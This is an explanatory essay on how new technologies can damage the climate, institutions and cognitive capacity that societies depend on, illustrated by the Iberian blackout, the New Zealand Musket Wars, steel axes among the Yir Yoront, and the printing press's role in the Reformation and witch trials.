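# Can new technology destabilise the conditions societies depend on, and which conditions matter most?

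## What societies depend on, and how a technology can damage it

A society depends on conditions that its members mostly take for granted, such as weather regular enough to farm by, courts and governments that people obey, and adults who can learn and weigh evidence. New technologies change what people can do, and some have damaged these conditions as a side effect. Seven cases, from muskets in New Zealand to AI systems that replace workers, bear on whether such damage can destabilise a society and which conditions would matter most if they failed.

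Societies pay little attention to conditions like electricity supply until they fail. Around midday on 28 April 2025, the power went out across mainland Spain and Portugal. Traffic lights went dark, metros closed, and people queued for cash because card payments no longer worked, according to the BBC's *'Everything went off'*. One passenger bound for Madrid was still on a stopped train four hours later, 200 kilometres from the city. In some areas the power took up to 16 hours to come back, as heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* noted, which was still quick for a failure of this size.

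Technologies can damage the things a society depends on, but they can also add to them. Two centuries ago, no society needed a power grid. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) argue in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that trying to do without electricity today would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, because healthcare and international trade would fail.

### Conditions, damage and breakdown

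A *basic condition* is something that a society needs in order to keep functioning and cannot quickly replace. If a bank fails and its competitors take over its customers within a week, that bank was not a basic condition, though the payment system as a whole may be. How quickly a replacement must arrive depends on the need. A city can manage for months without a land registry but for only a few days without drinking water. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar idea, the "critical system", for anything whose disturbance beyond some limit could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. That term applies to the whole species, whereas a basic condition can belong to one country or tribe.

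A *technological disruption* is a change in what people can do that a new technology brings about faster than laws, habits or ecosystems adjust. Business schools use "disruption" in a narrower and more positive sense, which comes from Clayton Christensen's work on how newcomers with cheap, simple products take markets from established firms. Hopster (2021), in *What are socially disruptive technologies?*, extends the concept to institutions, values and human thought, and adds that disruption never depends on the technology alone, since the same device can upset one society and leave another largely unchanged. Disruption is not always bad. Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren (2026), in *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose*, count birth control among their examples. They argue that disruption burdens people, who have to work out afresh what is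 right and how to act together, but that it may still end in moral progress.

A *breakdown* occurs when a condition deteriorates so far that a society can no longer do what it relied on that condition for. A smaller loss is *damage*. A grid that has lost some spare capacity but still runs the trains is damaged, whereas the Iberian grid on the afternoon of 28 April had broken down. The line is much harder to draw for a parliament or a school system. In *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which regions could best withstand a global disaster, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) propose measuring a society's losses against two baselines: how things stood before the event, and the minimum that people need to survive. Damage begins as soon as conditions fall below their earlier level, and breakdown can come long before survival is threatened, since courts can stop settling disputes without anybody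 starving.

Damage that a society can manage in stable times may become dire while the society is recovering from another disaster. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) calls this "latent risk". The damage also falls unevenly. *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* (Coninx and Löhr, 2025) points out that adapting to a new technology takes abilities and resources that some groups lack, so a condition people depend on can break down for one part of a population while the rest hardly notice.

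The worst outcomes fall into two grades. One, a *global catastrophe*, is an event that kills a large share of humanity or ends organised society over much of the world. Researchers disagree about how large the share must be. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites one proposal that sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another that sets it at 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, so it meets the first threshold but not the second. Kemp and colleagues reserve the term for a loss of 25% together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply, and admit that the figure is partly arbitrary. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, treat 10% as a rough guide rather than a rule, which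 seems the sensible way to use any of these figures.

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. A worldwide collapse from which people eventually recover is only a global catastrophe, according to the EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe*. The entry also lists the philosopher Toby Ord's three types of existential catastrophe, which are extinction, a collapse without recovery, and a dystopia without escape. Extinction is easy to recognise, but applying the rest of the definition requires a judgement about which futures were worth having, which is why Kemp and colleagues call it "deeply ambiguous". Arnscheidt and colleagues avoid the term.

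### Climate, institutions and cognitive capacity

The conditions at stake in the seven cases fall into three groups. The first is *climate*. Large farming societies with cities began to appear after the climate settled into its present stable period, the Holocene, about 12,000 years ago. Kemp and colleagues note that people have since lived most densely where the average yearly temperature is around 13 °C. A steady climate lets farmers choose crops and engineers set the height of bridges based on past weather. This group also includes the ozone layer, which shields living things from the sun's ultraviolet light, although ozone is strictly a matter of atmospheric chemistry rather than climate.

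An *institution* is a lasting set of rules and roles that people expect others to follow, such as a court, a church, a parliament or a property system. Institutions work mainly because of this expectation. A buyer pays for a field because strangers will treat the deed as valid, and the deed loses its value if enough people stop believing that. With working institutions, people who have never met can trade, settle quarrels and pool their resources in an emergency. Jehn and colleagues found that researchers repeatedly name effective governance as critical to surviving a disaster, reasoning that a society without it cannot mobilise its other resources. They cite findings that low corruption, trust in government and trust in other people predicted how countries fared early in the Covid-19 pandemic. However, their review included any factor that even one paper had linked to resilience, including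 on purely theoretical grounds, so it is better evidence of what specialists believe than of how much governance matters.

*Cognitive capacity* is a population's ability to learn, reason and judge evidence. Some of it belongs to individuals, and some is shared through textbooks, crafts, and specialists who know whom to ask. A society uses it to train successors for people who retire, notice problems, and tell sound remedies from bad ones. It is probably the hardest of the three to measure. Test scores capture only part of it, mostly what individuals can do.

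The groups overlap. Schools, for example, are institutions that produce cognitive capacity, and an emissions treaty is an institution that protects the climate. Avin and colleagues accept similar overlaps in their much longer list of critical systems.

The division also has no group for soil, fresh water, energy supply or public health, though all four meet the definition of a basic condition. The blackout in Spain and Portugal therefore falls outside all three groups. These omissions matter. Avin and colleagues warn that a long failure of water or electricity networks could do more harm than the event that caused it, and ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that soil erosion, deforestation and resource depletion could leave civilisation considerably less resilient, even if a direct path from there to extinction looks implausible. A comparison of climate, institutions and cognitive capacity cannot be used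 to judge whether losing topsoil would be worse than losing trust in the courts.

### Three routes to damage

The simplest way a technology can damage what societies depend on is through an unwanted by-product. Cars, for example, produce exhaust even when people use them as intended. The harm grows with the number of cars and falls mostly on people other than the driver, often years later, so the driver has little personal reason to stop.

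A technology can also change who holds power. When some people get a weapon or tool before their neighbours do, or an employer or ruler no longer needs a group's cooperation, rules that depended on the old balance of power lose their support. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of nuclear weapons, which changed how great powers weigh any conflict with each other. They also mention mass surveillance, which might permanently strengthen authoritarian governments against dissent, though they think this depends more on politics than on technology. Unlike pollution, which few people want, a shift in power usually benefits some people, who can be expected to defend it.

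The last route is the disuse of a human ability. *Cognitive offloading* means handing a mental task to a tool, which saves effort but removes practice. Someone who follows satellite navigation everywhere may never learn the streets. That can be worthwhile for a single driver, but offloading becomes a problem for society if too few people keep an ability that is needed when the tool fails or to check the tool's answers. The problem is worse if nobody is left to teach the ability. People may not notice the loss while the tool still works.

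One machine can do damage in several ways. If it takes over a craft, it may leave craftworkers' skills unused and also weaken their bargaining power.

### Four questions for each case

*Did the technology cause the change, or did something else happen at the same time?* Hopster gives the Covid-19 pandemic as a cautionary example. A virus started the disruption, and technologies such as video-conferencing then shaped what followed. Someone who knew only that office attendance fell between 2019 and 2021 while sales of meeting software rose might wrongly blame the software. Even a single event can have many causes. In findings published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's electricity grid operators, a 49-member expert panel traced the blackout to many interacting factors: oscillations, gaps in voltage control, and generators that disconnected and so caused others to disconnect. A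 century of religious conflict is unlikely to have a simpler explanation than a failure that unfolded in one day on a closely monitored system.

One of two especially good methods for this question is the *randomised trial*, in which researchers choose at random who gets a tool and then compare the groups. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, talent and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. A later difference too large to be chance must then come from the tool. This method can test how a piece of software affects a term's schoolwork, but researchers can't assign the printing press at random, and it would be unethical to give children lead to study its effects.

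A *natural experiment* is a study in which an accident of history or geography stands in for the lot. Suppose a radio station starts broadcasting and a ridge blocks the signal to some villages. (The numbers that follow are invented.) Beforehand, 60% of people in the villages with a clear signal trust the government, against 58% behind the ridge. Five years later the figures are 50% and 55%. Trust has fallen by 10 points in the first group and by 3 in the second, and the estimate of the radio's effect is the gap between those two changes:

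(60 − 50) − (58 − 55) = 7 percentage points

The 3 points that the researchers subtract represent the effect of everything else that happened in those years, such as a bad harvest. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the radio, trust would have fallen by the same 3 points on both sides of the ridge, which nobody can fully check. The assumption may be false if the villages behind the ridge were also poorer or further from the capital. Researchers therefore look at whether trust in the two groups rose and fell together in the years before the broadcasts began. They also worry that listeners will tell their neighbours over the ridge what they heard, which would make the comparison understate the effect.

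Both methods compare people who had the technology with people who did not, so both miss any effect that reached everyone. When a technology changes a whole country, such effects can make up most of its impact. Climate scientists have no unaffected Earth to use as a comparison, so they have to rely on physics and measurement instead.

*Did the society need the condition?* A society needed a condition if losing it left people unable to do something they had relied on, and nothing else could do the same job. A custom can die out, and the people who kept it can grieve for it, without any breakdown in the sense defined above. The answer may differ between groups within one society.

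*How long passed before anyone noticed?* In Spain and Portugal it took seconds. A slow poison or a fading skill can go unnoticed for decades, and by then the technology responsible may be in use everywhere. *Now You See It* (2021), an article on the supposed invisibility of infrastructure, describes an approach that holds that technology works only because people constantly maintain and repair it. On that view, the maintainers see trouble well before the public does, so there are two delays to measure: the time until somebody competent gave a warning, and the time until enough people believed it.

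A society can recover from losing a condition it depends on by repairing it or replacing it. Engineers repaired the Iberian grid, which restored the original condition. In other cases the original stays lost and something new serves the same function. Jehn and colleagues count that as resilience too, provided the society keeps its core capabilities, even if the original structures do not survive. A replacement deserves some suspicion, though, because it may serve different people from those who depended on the original. Some losses can be neither repaired nor replaced. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a change "practically irreversible" if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available at the time.

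All seven cases are on the list because something went wrong or because researchers fear that it will. The list can't be used to estimate how often new technologies do harm, because it leaves out the ones that do none. For example, Hopster mentions wastewater treatment, which has changed little in a century and supports many social practices, but a search for technological disasters would not find it. A case can establish that a particular route to damage exists and how it unfolded, step by step, in one place. The list probably also leaves out some harmful technologies, because nobody has noticed the damage yet.

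## Muskets in New Zealand and steel axes in northern Australia

Ships brought muskets to New Zealand early in the nineteenth century, and the tribes that got them first attacked those that had none. Historians call the fighting that followed, from about 1807 to the 1840s, the Musket Wars. The muskets' effect on relations between tribes is unusually easy to see because the guns arrived fully developed, at a few harbours, before Māori had rules for using them, and the country had no colonial government until 1840. A century later missionaries gave out steel axes in northern Australia, and the anthropologist Lauriston Sharp concluded that the axes were destroying a whole way of life. The evidence for his conclusion is much weaker than the evidence for the muskets' effect.

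Māori tribes had always fought, but within limits. Watters's *Musket wars* lists the ways they avoided battle: diplomacy, arranged marriages, gifts, escape, and *taua muru*, the customary seizure of an offender's property. When these failed, men fought hand to hand. NZHistory, the New Zealand government's history site, describes these wars as often ritualised, with relatively few deaths, though the losers sometimes had to move to poorer land. Muskets put at risk the customs that had kept these wars fairly small.

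### How the guns spread

The first Māori force to take muskets into battle lost to warriors with traditional weapons. In 1807 or 1808, at Moremonui in the far north, Ngāti Whātua warriors ambushed and beat a Ngāpuhi force that carried some guns. Traders sold Māori mostly old, poor muskets, and Keane (2012) adds in *Musket wars* that the buyers had too little powder to practise with. According to Scoop's *Sale of muskets a hit at Kerikeri Mission*, even a skilled user needed 15 to 20 seconds between shots, which is a long time when an enemy is charging.

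Ngāpuhi kept buying muskets, and their territory included the Bay of Islands, the port that European ships visited most. *Firearms on the fringe of empire* (Hepburn-Roper, 2022), a thesis that draws on Sydney shipping records, describes their early hold on the gun trade as a near monopoly. In 1820 their leader Hongi Hika, who had lost two brothers at Moremonui, travelled to England to help compile a Māori dictionary. NZHistory's *Hongi Hika* recounts that on the way home he traded most of the presents he had received there for 300 muskets in Sydney. At the New Zealand price of the time, about 200 baskets of potatoes per gun, the muskets would have cost about 60,000 baskets.

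Between 1821 and 1825 Hongi defeated tribes around Auckland, Thames, Waikato and Rotorua, and finally Ngāti Whātua. According to NZHistory's *The Musket Wars*, the historian Tom Brooking doubts that muskets were much use in the heat of battle, since they were awkward to load and unreliable beyond 50 metres. These faults matter less with several hundred muskets, because massed volleys make up for slow loading and poor aim. RNZ's *The Musket Wars* credits Hongi with introducing such volleys. *Food, warfare and the impact of Atlantic capitalism in Aotearoa/New Zealand* (Fitzpatrick 2004) explains that fortified villages, or *pā*, did not save the defenders because they fought from high, exposed platforms. These had worked well for throwing rocks at people below but made the defenders easy targets for gunfire.

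Most tribes had no royal presents to sell, so they traded potatoes, pigs and flax for guns. Custom required men to grow the *kūmara*, or sweet potato, whereas women and captives could grow potatoes, which Europeans had introduced. This left men free to fight for longer. Potatoes also fed war parties on long marches. Victorious tribes brought home captives, whose labour produced more goods to trade for more guns. The artist Augustus Earle, quoted in Scoop, wrote in 1827 that people planted potatoes, reared hogs and prepared flax "not for their own use or comfort" but to exchange for firearms. Pole, in *Flax/Harakeke*, a personal blog, blames the flax work for poor nutrition, bad health and many deaths.

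The fighting then spread. Fitzpatrick cites the historian James Belich, who sees three broad waves: the northern tribes attacked Waikato, Waikato attacked its neighbours, and those neighbours attacked the rest of the country. Ngāti Toa, for example, lost their home at Kāwhia to Waikato in 1821. They moved south under their chief Te Rauparaha and seized Kāpiti Island, where they could trade with Europeans. From about 1827 they raided the South Island. In 1835 two allied tribes invaded the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres to the east, and killed or enslaved the Moriori, a people who had given up war.

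By then guns were common. Hepburn-Roper counts more than 18,000 muskets shipped to New Zealand during the 1830s, or roughly one for every four or five Māori alive in 1840.

Nobody counted the dead, but Keane puts the likely toll at around 20,000, including indirect deaths. Other estimates run to 40,000, with perhaps 30,000 people enslaved or driven from their land. Campaigners for British intervention claimed 80,000 at the time, a figure Fitzpatrick dismisses. The population figures are nearly as uncertain, because the first modern census came only in 1857. The demographer Ian Pool, on whom Fitzpatrick relies, estimates about 100,000 Māori in 1769 and between 70,000 and 90,000 in 1840, but for much of the twentieth century scholars favoured starting figures of 200,000 or more. If Pool is right, 20,000 deaths would be a fifth of the population over about three decades, and 80,000 would have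 nearly emptied the country. His figures can't confirm the lower toll, because births, disease and better food also affected the size of the population.

Pool suspects the wars changed the population more through migration than through deaths. The land around present-day Auckland, once perhaps the most densely settled in the country, had few inhabitants by 1840.

### Why every tribe bought guns

The arms race can be understood as a choice that each tribe faced separately. The table below uses invented scores to show how well one tribe fares, counting its safety, its land, and the food it has left after trading for weapons.

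| | Other tribes have no guns | Other tribes have guns |
|---|---|---|
| **This tribe buys no guns** | 8 | 0 |
| **This tribe buys guns** | 10 | 4 |

Buying muskets raises a tribe's score from 8 to 10 if the others have none, and from 0 to 4 if the others have them. Each tribe therefore does better to buy whatever its neighbours do, so they all end up at 4 when they could all have stayed at 8. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The zero is the least artificial of these scores, because DigitalNZ's *The Musket Wars 1818* describes a tribe without muskets as completely defenceless and very likely to face annihilation or enslavement.

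An agreement to stay unarmed would have needed dozens of tribes, many with old grievances, to trust one another to turn the traders away, and nobody could have enforced it. Family ties made restraint possible within a tribe, although no custom achieved this between tribes. In 1819 northern and southern Ngāpuhi had access to muskets but fought each other with traditional weapons to avoid killing large numbers of their own kin.

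The table treats each tribe as a single person, though the captives who scraped flax had no say in the bargain. It also leaves out the period when only one side had guns, during which Ngāpuhi gained a great deal and most of the worst massacres seem to have happened.

### Custom, potatoes and the end of the large campaigns

Some historians think "Musket Wars" is the wrong name. Both NZHistory pages summarise Angela Ballara's argument that the wars grew out of *tikanga*, or custom, and the settling of old scores. In her view, they would have happened without muskets, which only made them more destructive. Belich suggests "Potato Wars", because the new crop made long campaigns possible.

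Ballara is probably right that there would have been wars anyway. Hongi had his brothers to avenge, and custom treated war as a legitimate answer to an offence. But old grievances do not explain why the tribe with the most guns won first, or why the fighting then spread as it did. Potatoes alone do not explain the timing either. Fitzpatrick reports that Māori in the Bay of Islands were growing "immense quantities" by 1805, more than a decade before the great campaigns. The crop seems to have been necessary for wars on that scale but not enough to start them. Ballara's "only more destructive" is also a large concession, because the institution was meant to limit the damage of war.

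Large campaigns became rare in the early 1830s, and the usual explanation is that all sides now had guns. Te Rauparaha found Ngāi Tahu, the main South Island tribe, much harder to fight once they had muskets, and in 1832 Waikato drove back a Ngāpuhi invasion. Builders also redesigned the *pā* so that defenders could shoot from a trench behind the inner stockade, and guns came to favour defence. Te Papa, the national museum, dates "uneasy truces" between the tribes to around 1830. The attack on the unarmed Moriori in 1835 fits this explanation, since the invaders were still willing to fight but could no longer expect easy victories at home.

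The explanation has weak points. Armed tribes still fought one another, as when Waikato's allies attacked Te Arawa at Maketū in 1836. Belich notes that Waikato passed up a major revenge attack on the north when the balance of weapons had moved in its favour, which a purely military account would not predict. Equal armament also does not always bring peace. Marginal Revolution's *Weapons, Wealth, and the Fates of Societies* (2026) carries the summary of an economic model in which deadly weapons deter violence only where people can expect a good return from peaceful work. The summary applies the model to West Africa and to Native American nations, where the gun trade brought escalating violence. It does not discuss New Zealand, but Māori who could sell potatoes to ships did have something to gain from peace.

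Exhaustion probably helped end the large campaigns. The warriors also had to produce food and trade goods, and after Hongi's death in 1828 no Ngāpuhi leader could raise armies as large as his. NZHistory lists European diseases as a further strain, though Pool argues that they could not spread quickly among such a scattered population before 1840. Christianity is a less likely cause, since missionaries were already living in the Bay of Islands when Hongi's armies set out from there. It may have helped the later truces hold, and in 1845 church and government officials talked a war party out of one of the last attacks. British annexation came in 1840, about a decade too late to explain why the large campaigns ended.

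Military balance thus replaced custom as the main limit on war, but it did not reverse earlier losses. The Native Land Court later fixed tribal boundaries as they stood in 1840, which made the conquests legally permanent. Ngāi Tahu, reduced to fewer than 2,000 people, sold almost the whole South Island between 1844 and 1857, partly because they feared their northern rivals would sell it first. In Fitzpatrick's view, the greater disaster came after annexation, when Māori lost most of their land to settlers and their numbers fell to about 42,000 by 1896.

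### Steel axes among the Yir Yoront

An axe can upset relations within a group without anyone using it as a weapon. The Yir Yoront lived by hunting and gathering on the west coast of Cape York Peninsula, in Queensland. Sharp did 29 months of fieldwork among them and their neighbours between 1933 and 1935. *Steel axes for stone-age Australians* (Sharp, 1952) describes how much of Yir Yoront social life had depended on the stone axe.

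Men made and owned the stone axes. Women used them constantly, for jobs such as cutting firewood, and had to ask a husband or another male relative to lend them one. Younger men had to ask their elders. With each request, the borrower acknowledged the owner's authority, and the owner could refuse. The stone came from quarries far to the south through a chain of trading partners. Men met these partners at large festivals, so the need for axes also gave separate groups a reason to gather and stay on good terms.

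Missions broke the older men's control over the supply of axes. According to Knowledge (XXG), an online encyclopaedia, older men at first avoided the missions, while young men and women worked there and earned steel axes. A wife with her own axe no longer had to ask for one, and some older men had to borrow from women or boys. Nobody needed a distant trading partner for axes any more, so the festivals lost one of their purposes. The steel axe did much the same work as the stone one, but the older men no longer decided who could have one. They lost authority much as workers lose bargaining power when an employer can manage without them.

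Each Yir Yoront clan had its *totems*, the animals, objects and events that myths linked to the clan and its land. The stone axe had a place in this scheme, but the steel axe and the many other European goods did not. Sharp also concluded that the steel axe was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system", and predicted that people would abandon their totemic beliefs.

John Taylor went to the nearby settlement of Edward River in 1968 to see what had happened, and reports in *Goods and Gods* that adults and children could still recite their main totems without hesitation. People had adapted the old myths to explain new facts. In one, a great grass hut burns down, and those who jump out first, unburnt, become white people. Men still owned the axes, and women still had to borrow them. Taylor thinks the anxiety Sharp saw was a short-lived worry about securing a regular supply of European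 goods, which the people of Edward River resolved by inviting the Anglicans to set up a mission.

Taylor's findings are strong evidence against the predicted collapse but weaker evidence about the rest. Most of the people at Edward River came from neighbouring groups, because many Yir Yoront had moved to another mission 65 kilometres to the south. Taylor (1984), the thesis behind the later article, also relies partly on people's memories for its account of life before the settlement. Some practices did disappear, including the large initiation ceremonies, which were last held at the settlement in 1946. But people were living on a mission by then, and that could have ended the ceremonies whatever tools they used.

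The main difficulty with the case is that steel axes arrived together with missionaries, paid work, new food and colonial rule, and nobody studied a similar group that got the axes without the rest. Even earlier, in 1864, white cattle drovers had killed many local people. Lauriston Sharp found no memory of the killings, but the anthropologist Nonie Sharp later reported that they were still fresh in people's minds, which is a reason for caution about any account that rests on one observer. Taylor describes widespread alcohol abuse, rape and frequent killings at Edward River, but he does not trace their origins, and nothing in his account or Lauriston Sharp's connects them to axes.

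Evidence from elsewhere supports the narrower claim that control over tools brings power. *The Revolution of the Ax*, a 1959 article on South America, describes how the Mojos of Bolivia, once peaceful farmers, hunted slaves for the Spanish to earn axes and knives. The Conibos of the Ucayali river threatened to kill their missionary if he kept giving tools to other people, because they wanted the supply for themselves.

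## The printing press and a century of religious conflict

In the early fifteenth century, the Catholic Church owed some of its authority to the scarcity of books, much as older Yir Yoront men owed some of theirs to the scarcity of stone axes. Books were slow and expensive to copy, so critics of the Church could seldom reach readers before the authorities could silence them. That changed after Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. In 1517 a German friar, Martin Luther, attacked abuses in the Church, and the split in western Christianity that followed contributed to wars that lasted until 1648. There is good evidence that printing helped Luther's movement spread, but the link between printing and the wars is much weaker.

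### Cheap copies and a loss of control

Scribes wrote out every copy of a book by hand, while a printer arranged metal letters into a page once, printed hundreds of copies from it, and reused the letters. According to *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012), Europe's presses had produced nearly eight million books by 1500. That may be more than scribes had produced in the previous thousand years.

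Book prices fell for over a century. In a summary of their research for LSE, the economists Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold put the fall at 2.4% a year. Dittmar (2019), in *The Economic Origins of Modern Science*, adds that a book often cost a year's wages in 1460 but less than a day's by the mid-1500s. These figures are hard to reconcile, since a price falling 2.4% a year for 90 years would end at about a ninth of its original level, not a two-hundredth. The wage comparison presumably compares heavy early volumes with slim later ones. Rubin's figure of around 85% for the total fall is close to what the annual rate implies and seems safer to use.

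The Church welcomed the printing press. Half of all books published between 1450 and 1520 were biblical texts, sermons and other religious works, according to *Print and the Reformation*, and printers came to depend on orders from Church and state. Printers especially liked indulgences, the certificates that promised buyers a lighter punishment for their sins, because each took only one side of one sheet and a single client paid cash for the whole batch.

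But printing also made unwelcome texts much harder to suppress. The Church could seize and burn a few dozen manuscripts. It was less able to stop printers in the Holy Roman Empire, a patchwork of princely territories and self-governing cities that covered most of German-speaking Europe. No guild rules or copyright restricted these printers. Because paper was expensive to transport, a successful pamphlet spread mainly through new editions printed in other towns, so a council that closed one workshop did not stop the others.

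### From pamphlets to war

Luther, who taught at the university in Wittenberg, Saxony, attacked the sale of indulgences in his *Ninety-five Theses* of October 1517. Within two months, printers as far away as Basel had published his writings, and by January 1518 papal theologians in Rome were examining the theses (Zhao 2023, *Rethinking “Distance From”*). The authorities therefore noticed Luther almost at once, though printing had been spreading for six decades.

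Between 1517 and 1520 Luther wrote 30 works, which sold more than 300,000 copies. A typical pamphlet was about eight pages long, so it was cheap and easy to hide. Few people could read well, but good readers read aloud to the others, and printers sold single sheets with rude pictures of the pope. Protestant printing outpaced Catholic printing, especially in German, according to the online collection German History in Documents and Images (2025).

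Pamphlets rarely converted a town by themselves. They usually first reached priests and educated townspeople, who preached the new ideas until the town council or the local prince took a side. Rubin cites a count in which 50 of the Empire's 65 imperial cities accepted the Reformation, at least for a time. Once a town did so, its rulers generally abolished the clergy's privileges and confiscated or destroyed Church property.

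Europeans had quarrelled with popes before the Reformation, but most disputes over doctrine or a bishop's rights could end in a judgment that both sides accepted. Once Lutheran princes stopped recognising Rome's judgments and Catholic princes refused to recognise the Lutherans' alternatives, nobody in the Holy Roman Empire could settle a religious dispute for everyone.

Peasants revolted across much of Germany between 1524 and 1526. Some quoted scripture, but Luther rejected their grievances. The emperor, Charles V, went to war with Lutheran princes in 1546. In the Low Countries, the Spanish Habsburgs burned nearly 2,000 Protestants between 1523 and 1555, and a long revolt against Spanish rule followed. Catholics and Protestants fought civil wars in France from 1562 to 1598.

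The worst of these conflicts, the Thirty Years' War, began in 1618 when Protestant nobles in Bohemia rebelled against their Catholic Habsburg king. Historians usually estimate that about 4.5 million to 8 million people died, or around 1% of the world's population. Hunger and disease killed far more people than battle did. The range is wide partly because many parish registers are missing, and partly because some of the people who disappeared from a village may have moved to a nearby town rather than died.

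The Thirty Years' War began in 1618, a century after Luther's theses. Catholic France paid for Protestant Sweden's army and later fought alongside it, because France's kings feared the Habsburgs more than they disliked heresy. Printing had helped create two hostile churches, and the war would have looked very different without them, but printing can't explain why Europe's rulers kept fighting for thirty years.

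### Cities with and without a press

Historians have long disagreed about whether the Reformation needed the press. Jared Rubin, an economist, compared European cities that had a press by 1500 with cities that had none. After allowing for other differences between them, he found that cities with presses were somewhat more likely to be Protestant by 1560 and 1600. The adjustment matters because printers preferred large towns and towns with a bishop, which also differed from the rest in other ways. Without it, cities with presses were, if anything, less likely to turn Protestant.

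These cities may also have differed in ways nobody recorded, such as how many people could read before printing arrived. To address this, Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz as what economists call an *instrument*. Gutenberg's associates kept the recipe for metal type secret for decades, so printing spread outwards from Mainz, but living near Mainz should not in itself have affected anyone's religion.

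A simplified example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose 60% of cities near Mainz have a press and 40% turn Protestant, while further away 40% have a press and 30% turn Protestant. If nearness to Mainz matters only because it brings presses, the effect of a press is

(40 − 30) / (60 − 40) = 0.5, or 50 percentage points

Rubin's own calculation also allows for population, bishops, universities, and distance from Wittenberg and from Zürich, where another reformer, Huldrych Zwingli, preached. The table shows how many percentage points more likely a city with an early press was to be Protestant than a city without one.

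| Year | Allowing for recorded differences | Using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | no clear effect | 52.1 |
| 1560 | 9.4 | 43.6 |
| 1600 | 11.0 | 28.7 |

The published version, *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2014), puts the effect at no less than 29 percentage points by 1600. Rubin attributes the jump between the columns to the Church's own demand for print, because strongly Catholic cities attracted presses but resisted reform, which hides the effect in the simpler comparison. That is plausible, but so large a jump could also mean that distance from Mainz reflects something other than access to printing. The effect for 1600 disappeared in one of Rubin's own checks, which used a different estimation method.

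Zhao gives reasons to doubt the instrument. By 1480 presses had reached more than 120 cities in what are now 12 countries, so a town's distance from Mainz could hardly have determined whether it had one by 1500. Nearby places also tend to be similar, so distance from almost anywhere can appear to matter. When Zhao simulated regions in which one randomly chosen point determined the outcome, distance from a different, irrelevant point was statistically significant 94% of the time. Using real German data, Zhao replaced distance from Wittenberg with distance from each of 25 other places, and 24 of those distances appeared to predict Protestantism. Distance from Rome was among them, with towns nearer Rome appearing more likely to become Protestant.

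Those replacements were for Wittenberg rather than Mainz, so they weaken Rubin's result without refuting it. Zhao's research on pamphlets points to a different limitation. When printers near Wittenberg and printers more than 400 kilometres away published the same Luther pamphlet, they did so within the same calendar year in 83% of cases. If pamphlets travelled that fast, people in towns without a press read them too, and comparing towns with and without presses misses any effect print had on both.

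In *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold (2019) asked whether the number of printers in a town mattered. Their data cover more than 295,000 publications from over 200 cities, according to an early draft, *New Media and Market Structure* (2017). They used the wording of titles to classify religious works as Protestant or Catholic. In an earlier paper, *Media, markets and institutional change*, they found that printers produced more Protestant works in towns where more firms were competing in 1517. Towns where Protestant ideas spread most were also more likely to pass laws setting up public schools and poor relief.

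Competition mattered because most printers worked for profit rather than for a religious cause. In their draft, Dittmar and Seabold mention an Erfurt printer who published both Luther and the papal decree condemning him. One more firm in a town cut book prices there by 25%, so rivals looked for something new to sell. A printer with no local competitors often had official contracts to protect, and town councils were at first hostile to reform.

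Dittmar and Seabold used printers' deaths to separate cause from coincidence. A death tended to disrupt arrangements that limited competition among a town's firms and let newcomers in, and there is little reason to think printers died sooner in towns already leaning towards Luther. This method seems more convincing than using distance from Mainz. However, it measures the effect of having more printers, so it can't show what would have happened with none. Most of the evidence also comes from one region. Pettegree and Hall (2004), in *The Reformation and the Book*, point out that the German experience has shaped how historians see print's role everywhere.

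### Manuals for witch-hunters

Printers also spread a new theory of witchcraft. Between 1450 and 1750 European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people as witches and executed around half of them. People had long believed in witches, but courts had rarely prosecuted them. In the fifteenth century some theologians began to describe witches as an organised conspiracy with the devil. Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican inquisitor, turned this theory into a handbook, *Malleus maleficarum*, in 1487. He encouraged ordinary judges to take up such cases and approved of torture and hearsay. Nuremberg's council was consulting the book by 1489, and by 1650 printers in nine cities had produced 28 editions.

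About a quarter of 553 towns and cities in and around the Empire held at least one witch trial. In any given year, the odds of a city holding its first trial were about 30% higher if printers had issued roughly three editions of the *Malleus* in the previous decade than if they had issued one. Cities were also more likely to hold a first trial after trials nearby. The *Malleus* figure is weak evidence because the number of recent editions was the same for every city in a given year, so the book's effect can't be separated from that of anything else frightening Europeans at the time. A city's distance from the places that printed the book made no difference to its odds, either because books circulated widely or because this one mattered less than its reputation suggests.

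Printers may also have issued the handbook because people already wanted witch trials, though several of the cities that printed it held few or none afterwards. Its use in court is better evidence of its influence. Officials in Trier, for example, used it in the early 1580s to justify and conduct their trials. The handbook probably helped turn scattered accusations into a legal routine, but war, religious rivalry and weak control over local judges also contributed.

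### Princes, Ottomans and Korean type

Luther's message suited many rulers because a prince who broke with Rome could take over monastery lands and their income at a time when armies were becoming more expensive. Cappelen and Hariri, in *Taking out the church, bringing in the state*, argue that the Reformation was more likely where rulers were strong enough to withstand a confrontation with the Church. Pamphlets had limited effect where a prince had decided to stay Catholic and could enforce that decision.

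Luther also benefited from timing. Ottoman armies besieged Vienna in 1529, and Charles V needed money and soldiers from the princes who were protecting the reformers. Rubin accepts that this threat pushed the emperor and the pope into concessions, and treats it as a complement to printing because it helps explain why the Reformation survived when it did, but not why one town converted and its neighbour did not.

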